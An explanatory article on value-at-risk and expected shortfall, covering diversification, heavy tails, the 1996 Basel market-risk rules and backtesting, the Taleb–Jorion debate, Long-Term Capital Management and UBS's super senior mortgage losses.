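# Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and risk metrics that miss the tail

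## What an average, value-at-risk and expected shortfall say about losses

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with a stated probability, such as 99%, over a stated period, such as one day. Banks use it to limit traders' risk and to decide how much capital to hold against market losses. It has been a standard tool of both banking and insurance regulation for about three decades (Chen, Lin and Wang, 2026, *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity*). Expected shortfall (ES), sometimes called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases, such as the worst 1%.

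Value-at-risk marks the point where the rare, large losses begin, but not how large they get. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national supervisors agree on common rules for banks, chose expected shortfall to replace it. The same difficulty arises outside banking. Scores of how well a country would cope with a disaster and rates of harmful output from AI systems also compress many possible outcomes into one figure.

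Before VaR, the usual measure of financial risk was variance, the average squared distance of a result from its mean. Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory made it central to the field in 1952. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2013) name two drawbacks in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* Variance is not finite for every kind of loss, so it cannot always be used, and it treats surprising gains the same as surprising losses. VaR and ES measure only the loss side.

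### From a list of losses to one number

All of these measures start from a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible loss over a stated period. Losses are positive numbers and gains are negative.

Suppose a bank records its loss on each of 1,000 trading days, counting gains as negative losses, and sorts the days from best to worst. The mean is the sum of all the losses divided by 1,000. A quantile is a cut-off in the sorted list. The 99% quantile, which is the 99% VaR, is the smallest loss that at least 990 of the days did not exceed, so it is the loss on the 990th day in the list. The 99% ES is the average loss over the remaining ten days, the worst 1%.

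In symbols, let L be the loss and p the level, such as 0.99. VaR at level p is the smallest x for which the probability that L is at most x reaches p:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(L) = \min\{x : P(L \le x) \ge p\}$$

ES at level p is the average of VaR over all the levels from p up to 1:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(L) = \frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du$$

The integral averages every quantile beyond the cut-off, as the bank averaged its ten worst days. If p is 0, the average covers the whole distribution, so ES equals the mean. Raising p narrows the average to rarer and worse cases.

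### Two portfolios with the same value-at-risk

In an invented example, portfolio A loses 10 on 1.5% of days and nothing otherwise. Portfolio B loses 10 on 1.4% of days and 1,000 on 0.1% of days, or about one day in four years of trading.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with no loss | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Days with a loss of 10 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Days with a loss of 1,000 | none | 0.1% |
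| Mean loss | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 99% VaR | 10 | 10 |
| 99% ES | 10 | 109 |

Both portfolios avoid a loss with probability 98.5%, which is below 99%, and lose at most 10 with probability at least 99%, so each has a 99% VaR of 10. B loses 1,000 on one tenth of its worst 1% of days and 10 on the rest, so its ES is 100 + 9 = 109. A loses 10 on all of its worst 1% of days, so its ES is 10.

The mean reflects the difference, but 1.14 is a poor figure to plan around. It is far below any loss B can make, so a bank with capital of 1.14 would fail on the first day B lost money. A stricter VaR doesn't help much either. At 99.9%, the VaR of B is still 10, because B loses 10 or less on exactly 99.9% of days. Above that level, it jumps to 1,000.

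In *Expected Shortfall* (2001), Carlo Acerbi and Dirk Tasche describe VaR as the answer to the question "What is the minimum loss incurred in the A% worst cases of our portfolio?" ES is the answer to the same question with "expected" in place of "minimum". They reasonably thought it strange that the first question had become the most frequent one in financial risk management.

The Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, a chapter of its current rulebook, describes VaR as "a measure of the worst expected loss", but VaR is neither the worst loss nor an expected one in the statistical sense. The same chapter describes ES as the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR. This is nearly right, but it fails for both portfolios. In A no loss exceeds 10, so there is nothing to average. In B the only loss above 10 is 1,000, so the average is 1,000. If "exceeding" also covers losses equal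 to the VaR, the average for B is 76, because it then includes all 1.5% of losing days. The exact ES is 109, the average over only the worst 1% of days. These readings all agree for a smooth distribution, in which no single loss amount has a positive probability, but not for loans and bonds, which either pay or default.

Like VaR, ES can be the same for portfolios with different tail losses. A third portfolio that loses 109 on 1.5% of days, and never loses more, also has a 99% ES of 109. Because ES averages losses over the worst 1% of days, a rare ruinous loss and a more frequent moderate one can produce the same figure.

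### Why value-at-risk can punish diversification

A second fault appears when two portfolios are put together. In the late 1990s four mathematicians, Philippe Artzner, Freddy Delbaen, Jean-Marc Eber and David Heath, asked what any sensible measure of risk ought to satisfy. They thought of such a measure as an amount of capital: the smallest sum that, added to an unacceptable position and safely invested, would make the position acceptable. In *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999) they proposed four properties and called a measure with all four coherent. Written for losses, with ρ as the measure, they are:

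- Monotonicity. If one portfolio never loses more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Homogeneity. Holding h times as much of the same portfolio means h times the risk: ρ(hL) = hρ(L).
- Translation invariance. Adding a sum a in cash lowers the risk by exactly a: ρ(L − a) = ρ(L) − a.
- Subadditivity. The risk of two portfolios together is at most the sum of their separate risks: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂).

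VaR satisfies the first three properties but can fail the last, subadditivity. Suppose two bonds each lose 100 with probability 0.7% and nothing otherwise, and their defaults are independent. Each bond has a 99.3% chance of losing nothing, which is above 99%, so its 99% VaR is 0. The chance that neither defaults is 0.993 × 0.993, or about 98.6%, which is below 99%. The VaR of the pair is therefore 100, although the separate VaRs add up to 0.

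ES, by contrast, is lower for the pair than for the two bonds added separately, as it should be with diversification. For a single bond, the worst 1% of cases includes the whole 0.7% chance of losing 100, so ES is 70, and the two separate figures add up to 140. For the pair, the worst 1% consists almost entirely of cases in which one bond defaults, plus a chance of about 0.005% that both do. The average loss in those cases is about 100.5, well below 140.

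If the two bonds instead default together or not at all, the pair loses 200 with probability 0.7%. This holding is worse than the independent pair because it has no diversification, but its 99% VaR is 0 because it loses nothing 99.3% of the time. A manager who minimised VaR would therefore choose it. Its ES is 140, higher than the independent pair's, so ES ranks the two pairs correctly.

Acerbi and Tasche pointed out that if a regulator sets capital for each branch of a bank according to that branch's own risk, the total may not be enough for the whole bank unless the risk measure is subadditive. For example, if each of 100 desks holds one such independent bond, every desk has a 99% VaR of 0, but the bank has a VaR of 300. Acerbi and Tasche concluded that a measure that is not subadditive does not deserve to be called a risk measure, and compared using one to reading the temperature off a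 barometer.

ES always passes because the ten worst days of the combined portfolio need not be the ten worst days of either part. On those days each part therefore loses, on average, no more than it does on its own ten worst, and adding the two parts gives the inequality. This argument depends on averaging exactly the worst 1% of days. Acerbi and Tasche's *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (2002) shows that the shortcut of averaging all losses at or beyond the VaR fails with bonds much like these. Here that average would be 0.7 for each bond alone, since every outcome is at or beyond a VaR of 0, and about 100 for the pair.

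Emmer and colleagues explain that VaR is subadditive at every level above 50% when losses have an elliptical distribution, a family that includes the bell curve. A bank whose positions all followed the bell curve would therefore never have this problem. Even the two bonds have it only in a band of levels. At 99.5%, for example, each bond has a VaR of 100 and so does the pair. But banks hold many positions that resemble the bonds, with a small steady income and a rare large loss, and such a loss can lie just beyond the chosen level.

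### Heavy tails

The tail of a loss distribution is the part that covers rare, large losses. In a heavy tail, the probability of a loss falls so slowly with its size that a few events can account for most of the total loss. The bell curve has a light tail, in which a loss of six standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) is less than a millionth as likely as a loss of three.

The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss greater than x is

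$$P(L > x) = x^{-\alpha}, \quad x \ge 1.$$

The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, doubling the size of a loss divides the probability of exceeding it by four, however large the loss is. More generally, a distribution has tail index α if its far end thins out at the rate set by α, whatever its shape nearer the middle.

For a Pareto loss with α greater than 1, the formulas above imply that ES equals VaR multiplied by α/(α − 1). With α = 2, the 99% VaR is 10 and the ES is 20, and the worst 1% of cases account for a tenth of the expected loss. With α = 1.1, the VaR is about 66 and the ES about 724, and the worst 1% account for roughly two thirds. For a bell curve centred on zero, the 99% ES is only about 15% above the VaR. The size of losses beyond the VaR therefore depends on the shape of the tail, and a reader cannot work it out from the VaR alone.

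At α = 1 the mean becomes infinite, and the average of a growing sample never settles because ever larger losses keep moving it. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that ES is then infinite too, while VaR stays finite. At 99%, VaR is 100. An infinite ES is at least a warning, but it can't be used as an amount of capital.

These extreme cases also cast doubt on the idea that subadditivity is part of the definition of risk. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) compares one Pareto loss of infinite mean with an equal share in a pool of several such independent losses. The pooled share is at least as likely as the single loss to exceed any given threshold. Anyone who prefers smaller losses should therefore refuse to pool, and a VaR that rises with pooling reflects a real disadvantage. For two independent Pareto losses with α = 1, the 99% VaRs are 100 each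 and about 205 together. Chen and colleagues extend the result to losses with different tail indices and show that, for independent losses with finite means, VaR cannot be superadditive (larger for the whole than for the sum of the parts) at every level at once. The two bonds are consistent with this, since their VaR was no longer superadditive at 99.5%.

Researchers fit infinite-mean models to catastrophe and insurance losses, even though real losses are finite. Pooling can increase risk even when the mean is finite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* cites earlier work by Ibragimov and Walden on a related family of distributions, in which diversification still made the portfolio more spread out when losses were capped at a sufficiently high level.

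### The measure and the data

The discussion so far has taken the probabilities as given, but in practice a bank has to estimate them, usually from past prices. Choosing the data is a separate decision from choosing the measure. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) quotes a warning to regulators that "there is more to risk measurement than the choice of a 'risk measure'".

Portfolio B shows how much the choice of data can matter. A bank that estimates risk from the last 250 trading days, roughly a year, has about a 78% chance of finding no loss of 1,000 in its record. If it finds none, the ES it computes for B will be at most 10, the same as for A, and the better formula will have made no difference. (Whether ES can be estimated and tested reliably is disputed.) Suppose the bank instead uses VaR, the cruder measure, with data from a crisis year in which B lost 1,000 on five days out of 250.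 The 99% VaR is then 1,000, which reveals the risk that ES computed from a quiet year misses.

Stressed calibration means estimating a measure from a past period of severe losses instead of recent data. The reform that introduced ES included it. *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, describes the change as a move from VaR to an ES measure of risk under stress. Because the rule changed the formula and the data at the same time, any increase in a bank's required capital under it may come from either.

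## How value-at-risk became a bank rule, and the warning of 1998

J.P. Morgan, then one of the largest American banks, made VaR a common tool by giving its method away. Its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, had asked for a daily report on the risks of the whole firm. In 1994 the bank published the research behind that report as RiskMetrics, and it later spun off the team that maintained it as the RiskMetrics Group. By 1996 VaR was the basis of an international rule on bank capital. In 1998 an admired hedge fund that relied on VaR nearly went bankrupt.

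### RiskMetrics, step by step

In MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics*, a later restatement, the method comes down to two assumptions. Returns on each risk factor (a price or interest rate that drives the value of a portfolio) follow a bell curve. The best estimate of their volatility, or standard deviation, comes from an average of past squared returns in which recent days count for more. For daily data the rule is

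$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = 0.94\,\sigma_t^2 + 0.06\,r_t^2$$

where σₜ is the volatility forecast for today, rₜ is today's return and σₜ₊₁ is the forecast for tomorrow. Today's squared return gets a weight of 6%, yesterday's 5.6%, and so on, so the latest 50 trading days carry about 95% of the weight. The 95% VaR is then 1.65 times the volatility, because a bell-curve variable falls more than 1.65 standard deviations below its mean 5% of the time.

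Suppose daily volatility is 1% and the market then falls 3% in a day. The new variance is 0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 3² = 1.48, so volatility rises to about 1.22%. The VaR of a $100 million holding rises from $1.65 million to about $2.0 million, but only after the bank has lost $3 million, nearly twice the forecast VaR. If the market then returns to typical moves of 1%, half of the added variance disappears within about 11 trading days.

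The bell curve also fixes the shape of the tail, so the 99% VaR is always 1.41 times the 95% VaR, and ES is a fixed multiple of each. A bank that relied on RiskMetrics and whose holdings rose and fell in proportion to prices would therefore have learned nothing new by switching from VaR to ES.

For a whole portfolio, the bank also needs the correlations between its holdings. Two unrelated holdings of $100 million, each with a volatility of 1%, have a joint volatility of $1.41 million rather than $2 million, because their bad days seldom coincide. The main input is therefore a covariance matrix, a table that combines all the volatilities and correlations, and any error in a correlation carries into the VaR.

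### Why regulators accepted banks' own models

In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed to set capital for market risk with a standardised approach, a formula that the regulator fixes for every bank. The banks objected, and the Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) lists their complaints. They said the formula gave them no reason to improve their risk systems and too little credit for diversification, and would make them calculate the same risk in two different ways. Many also argued that their own models were far more accurate.

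To check, the Committee asked fifteen banks in 1994 to run the same portfolio of about 350 positions through their models and report a ten-day VaR at the 99% level. The answers differed widely, partly because of ambiguities in how to enter the portfolio and differences in how finely the models treated options. After the Committee allowed for these, slightly over half of the answers fell close together. The rest remained well apart, partly because some banks used a few months of prices and others several years. The Committee still found the results reassuring enough to go ahead. This was generous, because the exercise compared the banks' models with each other and not with actual losses.

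Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, argued that internal models should bring required capital closer to each bank's true risk, and that supervisors and investors could use the results to compare banks with each other and over time. A fixed formula can give two banks the same capital charge even if only one has hedged its positions.

The Basel Committee published the final rule in January 1996 as the *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (1996). It let banks use either the standardised approach or an internal model, and supervisors had until the end of 1997 to apply it. American regulators published a joint version that September, according to *Bulletin 1996-49* (1996) from the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks.

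The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the terms for a bank with an internal model:

- It had to calculate VaR every day at the 99% level.
- The VaR had to cover a ten-day price move, but the bank could calculate a one-day figure and multiply it by 3.16, the square root of ten.
- Its price data had to go back at least one year.
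- Its capital charge was the higher of the previous day's VaR and three times the average VaR of the preceding sixty business days.

For the $100 million holding with a daily volatility of 1%, the one-day VaR at 99% is $2.33 million, the ten-day VaR is about $7.4 million and the capital charge is about $22 million.

The Committee chose ten days because a bank may not be able to sell quickly in a bad market. The square-root shortcut works if each day's loss is independent of the last and equally variable. The variances of independent losses add up, so ten days have ten times the variance of one day and √10 times the volatility. The shortcut fails when one bad day makes another more likely, and it fails for options, whose values do not move in proportion to prices. In 1995 the Committee had ruled out the shortcut for options, but the final rule allowed it for a transitional period.

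Banks complained that a multiplier of 3 was too high. The Committee replied that capital had to cover losses that build up over an extended period, and that the models had known weaknesses. Changes in market prices have fatter tails than the bell curve, volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and no model adequately captures exceptional events. The multiplier therefore allowed for tail losses, but it was the same however large those losses could be. Portfolios A and B in the previous section have the same one-day VaR at 99%, so a bank that multiplied that figure by 3 would hold the same capital for both, although B can lose a hundred times as much in a day.

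The Committee had also recognised the danger of calm data. Its 1995 proposal warned that a short sample could give a very low measure of risk if it fell in an unusually long stable period, and suggested that banks might have to calculate VaR over both a long and a short sample and use the higher result. The final rule dropped this idea as not worth its cost and kept only the one-year minimum. (RiskMetrics' factor of 0.94 would not have met it, because the Committee applied the minimum to the effective length of a weighted sample.)

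The final rule also gave banks more freedom over correlations. In 1995 the Committee had wanted them to add up the VaRs for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities, because past correlations between these markets might not hold under stress. The 1996 version let banks use the correlations they had observed if supervisors approved the method.

### How the backtest worked

Supervisors needed some way to check the models. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), each bank compared its one-day VaR with its result on each of the last 250 trading days and counted the exceptions, the days on which the loss was larger than the VaR. An accurate 99% model should produce two or three. More exceptions raised the multiplier:

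| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the multiplier of 3 | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 0 | – |
| Yellow | 5 | 0.40 | 10.8% |
| Yellow | 6 | 0.50 | 4.1% |
| Yellow | 7 | 0.65 | 1.4% |
| Yellow | 8 | 0.75 | 0.4% |
| Yellow | 9 | 0.85 | 0.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 | below 0.1% |

The additions are rough estimates of the increase needed to bring the model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. Under a bell curve, the 99% cut-off is about 1.14 times the 98% cut-off, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4. The Committee noted that fat tails might require a larger increase. A bank in the yellow zone could avoid the increase by showing that its model was sound, but in the red zone the increase was meant to be almost automatic.

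The test was weak, as the Committee acknowledged, because there were so few exceptions to count. A model that covers only 98% of days has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. One that covers 97% still has a 12.8% chance, even though the true 99% VaR is nearly 25% higher than the model's figure if results are normally distributed. These probabilities assume that exceptions are independent, but they tend to cluster in a crisis.

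The count also did not reflect the size of each loss. Against a VaR of 10, a loss of 1,000 on portfolio B is one exception, just like a loss of 11. A bank that held B could therefore stay in the green zone for years. The Committee said that losses far above VaR were of greater concern and that supervisors could consider them when deciding on a penalty. But the zones depended only on the number of exceptions, and a bank in the green zone faced no penalty, whatever the size of its losses.

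### Taleb and Jorion

The best-known objections came from Nassim Taleb, an options trader. In a 1996 interview with Derivatives Strategy, *The World According to Nassim Taleb*, he argued that financial engineers were wrong to treat markets like bridges, because engineers can capture physical relationships well while models of society depend on strong assumptions. Philippe Jorion, a finance professor and VaR textbook author, defended the measure, and Taleb replied in *Against Value-at-Risk* (1997). By Taleb's account, they agreed on many core points but drew different conclusions. Taleb wanted to suspend VaR as "potentially dangerous malpractice", while Jorion wanted to supplement it with other methods.

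The technical disagreement between Jorion and Taleb was about how well anyone can estimate the probability of rare losses. Jorion had argued that daily volatility is much easier to estimate than daily return. This is true in a stable market with bell-curve returns, where 250 days of data give the volatility to within about 5%. But Taleb denied that markets were stable enough, and said that volatility changes too much to forecast. The problem is worse in the tail, because 250 days contain only two or three losses beyond the 99% cut-off, so everything the model implies about larger losses comes from the assumed curve.

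Taleb also claimed that markets had repeatedly produced moves of 7 to 30 standard deviations, and listed seven years between 1985 and 1995 in which he said events had refuted the models. He gave no calculations. Under a bell curve, a daily loss of seven standard deviations, the low end of his range, should happen about once in three billion years of trading. Such losses are strong evidence against the bell curve but not against VaR itself, because a bank can calculate VaR by historical simulation, which applies past price changes to its current portfolio and doesn't assume any particular curve.

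Taleb replied that the next crisis will not look like the last, because people adjust. Bond prices rose sharply in the crash of 1987, and traders who expected the same in the smaller crash of 1989, including Taleb, lost money. He therefore preferred to list scenarios, without probabilities, and calculate how much a firm would lose if certain prices reached certain levels. He also thought that VaR would encourage untrained people to take risks and give bankers an excuse when those risks went wrong.

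In *Take a chance on this*, a review of a later book by Taleb, Jorion (2001) agreed that recent data cannot measure infrequent risks. But he argued that stress tests, in which a bank estimates its losses in a chosen crisis, were no different from what Taleb proposed, and that both were limited by people's ability to imagine the worst case. This is a fair reply on method. The Committee had required stress tests since its first proposal for internal models, but the results did not enter the capital formula, so a bank whose test showed a ruinous loss could have the same minimum capital as one whose test did not. Taleb's list has a similar gap because it gives no probabilities, so a regulator still has to decide which scenarios a bank must be able to survive.

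### Long-Term Capital Management

One of Taleb's rules of thumb was to beware of traders who make a steady income, because they "tend to blow up". John Meriwether, a former head of bond trading at Salomon Brothers, founded the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. Its directors included the economists Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who shared a Nobel prize in 1997. *Risk Budgeting*, a book on portfolio risk, puts the fund's return at nearly 30% a year over four years, with less variance than the American stock market.

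The fund told its investors to expect a daily standard deviation of $45 million and a monthly one of $206 million, against capital of about $5 billion. The monthly figure is the daily one multiplied by the square root of 21, the number of trading days in a month. If returns followed a bell curve, the 99% VaR for a month would be about $480 million, less than a tenth of the fund's capital.

Many of LTCM's trades were bets that the prices of two similar assets would move closer together. Such trades can combine enormous positions with modest volatility. In an invented example, a fund buys one bond and sells short a similar one (it borrows the bond and sells it). Each bond has a daily volatility of 0.5%, and the correlation between them is 0.99, so the volatility of the gap between them is 0.5% × √(2 × 0.01), or about 0.07%. To reach a volatility of $45 million a day, the fund would need about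 $64 billion on each side. If the correlation falls to 0.90, the volatility of the same trade rises to $142 million a day, although each bond's own volatility is unchanged.

At the start of 1998 LTCM had roughly $25 of assets for every dollar of capital. In August Russia defaulted on its debt, and investors around the world moved to the safest and most easily traded assets. LTCM had expected certain price gaps to narrow, but many of them widened at the same time. The fund lost more than $1.7 billion that month, over eight times its stated monthly standard deviation, and more than $4 billion over the year. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brokered a rescue in which 14 banks put in about $3.6 billion.

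In *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, Jorion (2000) reconstructed the fund's risk from public information and concluded that LTCM had severely underestimated it because the fund relied on a short history and concentrated its bets. He also criticised LTCM for choosing its positions with the same covariance matrix that it used to measure their risk. Maximising return at a given level of measured risk selects for trades whose risk the matrix understates, so the measured risk of the chosen portfolio is too low even if the errors in the matrix are random. Jorion added that this method pushed the fund towards trades that looked like safe profits in recent data but were really bets against extreme events. He compared them to selling options, where the seller collects a small fee most of the time and occasionally pays out a large sum.

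ES would have made little difference if LTCM had calculated it from the same volatility and bell curve, because the error lay in the data and the assumed curve. LTCM's 99% monthly ES would have been about $550 million, compared with a VaR of $480 million and a loss of more than $1.7 billion.

LTCM was not a bank, so the 1996 amendment did not apply to it, but the amendment's formula would not have prevented its collapse either. A daily standard deviation of $45 million gives a ten-day VaR of about $330 million at 99%, and a capital charge of about $1 billion. The fund had about five times that much capital and still needed a rescue. Leverage was a simpler check. The fund held $25 of assets for every dollar of capital, so a 4% fall in the value of the assets would wipe it out. In 1997, Taleb had blamed earlier disasters on extreme leverage that a clerk could have spotted with an abacus. Leverage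 is a cruder measure than VaR because it ignores hedges, but it does not depend on correlations staying the same.

LTCM's lenders could not make the calculation. Roger Lowenstein's book on the fund, *When Genius Failed*, suggests that they knew neither its strategies nor its total debt and relied on its partners' reputation, according to a review by Feldman (2000).

### What changed after 1998

The Basel Committee's main response was guidance, issued in January 1999, that urged banks to find out more about highly indebted clients such as hedge funds and to set tighter limits on their exposure to them. It did not rewrite the VaR formula. The publication history in the Committee's *Amendment to the capital accord to incorporate market risks* (2005) lists no modification between September 1997, before the collapse, and November 2005. The 2005 version kept the 99% level, the ten-day horizon,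 the one-year minimum and the multiplier of 3.

Meanwhile, the Committee had begun a wider overhaul of its capital rules, known as Basel II. Jón Daníelsson of the London School of Economics and six co-authors criticised it in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001). They argued that VaR was a poor measure when better ones were available, and that the statistical models behind it underestimated the risk of different assets falling together. Their most distinctive objection was that the models treated market risk as coming from outside the banks, when banks' own trading helps cause it.

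The RiskMetrics example shows how this can happen. After a 3% fall, the VaR of the $100 million holding rises from $1.65 million to $2.0 million. If the traders' VaR limit is $1.65 million, they must sell about $18 million of the holding. One bank can do this without much effect on prices, but if many banks have similar holdings, models and limits, they all sell at once, prices fall further, and VaR rises again the next day. A model based on data from calm markets doesn't account for these sales, because no one was forced to make them in those markets.

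The Committee's formula partly guards against such a spiral. Because it averages VaR over sixty days, a 22% rise in VaR raises the average by less than 0.4% on the first day, so required capital rises slowly. But the averaging doesn't affect the daily limits that banks set for their own traders. It also keeps required capital low at the start of a crisis, when most of the sixty days in the average are still calm ones.

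## UBS and the super senior mortgage securities, 2007–08

UBS wrote down American mortgage securities and related debt by about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. About half of this, $21.7 billion, came from "super senior" securities that the bank had treated as almost riskless in its risk reports. Both figures are from *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's public summary of its investigation. Most of the rest came from other trading in American mortgage debt, including that of Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment unit that accounted for about 22% of the total. By April 2008 UBS had written down $37.4 billion, the most of any bank up to then, according to AP's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008).

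UBS published its own account, the Shareholder Report, that April. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared the underlying inquiry with outside lawyers and accountants. The Commission conducted its own interviews but also relied on the bank's inquiry, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

### From mortgages to super senior tranches

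Before the crisis, American lenders sold many of their mortgages to investment banks, which pooled thousands of loans and issued bonds that paid out from the borrowers' repayments. Many of the loans were subprime, meaning the borrowers had weak credit records.

The bonds came in layers called tranches. When borrowers defaulted, the lowest tranche took the first losses, and each higher tranche lost money only after the one below it was worthless. Rating agencies therefore gave the top tranches their best grade, AAA. Lower tranches had grades such as BBB and paid more interest.

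A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process. A bank buys bonds, often the BBB tranches of many mortgage pools, and issues new tranches that pay out from those bonds. The super senior tranche absorbs losses last, after even the other AAA tranches of the same CDO, so investors thought it virtually free of risk and it paid very little interest.

In an invented example, each mortgage pool has a BBB tranche that absorbs losses between 5% and 8% of the pool. A CDO buys the BBB tranches of many pools. Its lower tranches absorb losses up to 40% of the CDO, and the super senior tranche makes up the other 60%. The table shows what happens if every pool suffers the same loss. The last column assumes that the owner has bought protection against the first 3% of losses on the super senior tranche.

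| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the super senior tranche | Loss left after the 3% hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6% | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 6.5% | 50% | 17% | 14% |
| 7% | 67% | 44% | 41% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The super senior tranche loses nothing until the pools lose 6.2%, and it is worthless when they lose 8%. It is safe if only some pools do badly. For example, if a quarter of the pools lose 8% and the others lose less than 5%, the CDO loses 25% and its lower tranches absorb the whole loss. The tranche is in danger when many pools do badly together, as they would if house prices fell across the country. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, explains that the rating agencies understated this risk because they estimated how often defaults coincide using data from a period of rising house prices.

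### Why UBS kept $50 billion

UBS's CDO desk created CDOs and sold most of the tranches, but few investors wanted the super senior ones because they paid so little. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) found that UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup increasingly kept the senior tranches of their own deals. It also found that, at least towards the end of the mortgage boom, the business worked only because banks such as these kept the super senior tranches.

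Unsold stock explains only part of the holding, however. UBS had bought $20.8 billion of its $50 billion from third parties, according to a passage of the Shareholder Report quoted in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*, by the financial blogger Felix Salmon. Salmon had thought the day before that banks held super senior tranches because they could not sell them, but he withdrew the idea when he saw this figure.

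UBS bought more because the trade looked profitable. Its AA+ credit rating let it borrow at low interest rates, and it passed the money on to all its businesses on the same terms, however risky or hard to sell their assets were. The CDO desk could therefore earn a small margin between the interest on a super senior tranche and the cost of funding it, but it needed a large holding to earn much. At an assumed margin of 0.2 percentage points, $5 billion of securities earns $10 million a year and $50 billion earns $100 million. The eventual loss of $21.7 billion would equal 217 years of income at $100 million a year.

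Pay and strategy both encouraged UBS to build up its mortgage holdings. Bonuses depended on gross revenue, with "no formal account taken of the quality or sustainability of those earnings", according to the Shareholder Report, as quoted by Swissinfo. UBS's directors wanted the investment bank to catch up with its competitors. Some competitors began to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, but UBS's super senior holdings were still growing in the first half of 2007.

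### How the risk disappeared from the reports

A VaR system replaces each position with exposures to a set of standard risk factors, such as interest rates. According to Jorion, UBS treated its AAA mortgage tranches as ordinary AAA corporate bonds. Their VaR therefore depended on how much AAA corporate bond yields usually moved, not on American house prices. It also left out the steep losses in the table above, because the value of an ordinary bond does not collapse when losses in a mortgage pool rise from 6% to 8%.

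Better price data would not necessarily have helped. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, says the bank based its VaR and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth". Jorion compares a super senior tranche to a put option that the bank had sold, in effect a promise to cover someone else's losses if house prices fell far enough. The tranche's price barely moved until they did. UBS also valued these securities with a model. The rating agency Moody's criticised this in November 2007 because the model could produce smaller write-downs than the market indexes that other banks used (quoted in *UBS startles market with $14 billion writedown*). Model prices can change more slowly than market prices, so they can make an asset look less volatile than it is.

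The hedges made the remaining risk look even smaller. UBS used two main kinds. In the first, a specialist bond insurer guaranteed an individual tranche. The Commission found that UBS had not allowed for the fact that such an insurer is more likely to fail when the CDOs it insures lose value, which is when the bank would need the guarantee.

The second kind covered positions that UBS called Amplified Mortgage Portfolio, or AMPS, super seniors. Here the bank typically bought protection on only 2% to 4% of the position's face value. According to the Shareholder Report passages that Salmon quoted, UBS's analysts had studied past price movements and concluded that this was enough to cover any loss. The desk then treated the position as fully hedged. If the bank had hedged all $50 billion at 4%, the protection would have paid at most $2 billion. By the end of 2007, AMPS positions accounted for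 about 63% of the super senior losses. Super seniors made up half of the bank's $18.7 billion of write-downs at that point, so the AMPS losses were roughly $5.9 billion.

Hedged positions counted as "VaR neutral", and the Commission found that key internal risk reports left them out. Senior managers received figures only for net positions, so a holding with 2% protection was left out of the total just as a fully protected one was. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of such securities, and positions with no measured VaR did not count toward a VaR limit. They also needed little regulatory capital. No one gave senior managers a concise overview of the bank's subprime holdings. In August 2007, the bank's exposure to the whole American mortgage market was 173.8 billion Swiss francs in positions that would lose if the market fell and 66.1 billion in positions that would gain.

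The method even made further deals look prudent. The desk left bonds unhedged while it collected them for a new CDO, then kept the super senior tranche of the completed CDO and hedged it. The managers in charge therefore believed that each completed deal reduced the bank's risk.

UBS's most senior executives relied mainly on stress tests rather than VaR, but these also used historical statistics. The Commission called the scenarios "far too optimistic". Jorion had warned that stress tests are limited by people's imagination, but UBS had considered more severe assumptions and discarded them as unrealistic.

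Backtests gave no early warning either. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reports that UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. An accurate model would have produced about 20 in the years between. The absence of any suggests that the bank's VaR was, if anything, too high for its daily results, even as the bank accumulated losses that the model could not detect.

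The same misplaced trust in ratings affected UBS's emergency reserve. The desk that managed the bank's liquidity held $25 billion to $30 billion of AAA and AA securities, with 95% of the underlying assets in the United States, according to FX Markets' *Carry trades added to UBS subprime woes*. Traders and risk controllers assumed they could sell these securities within a month at an acceptable price. They could not, and the Commission put the write-downs on the reserve at $1.99 billion.

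### Whether expected shortfall would have looked different

Jorion compares super senior tranches to sold options, which can cause rare, extreme losses. To find such losses, he advised examining the losses beyond VaR, for example with ES. But ES calculated from pre-2007 data would probably have missed the losses on super senior tranches because, according to Jorion, none of the later price falls appeared in that data.

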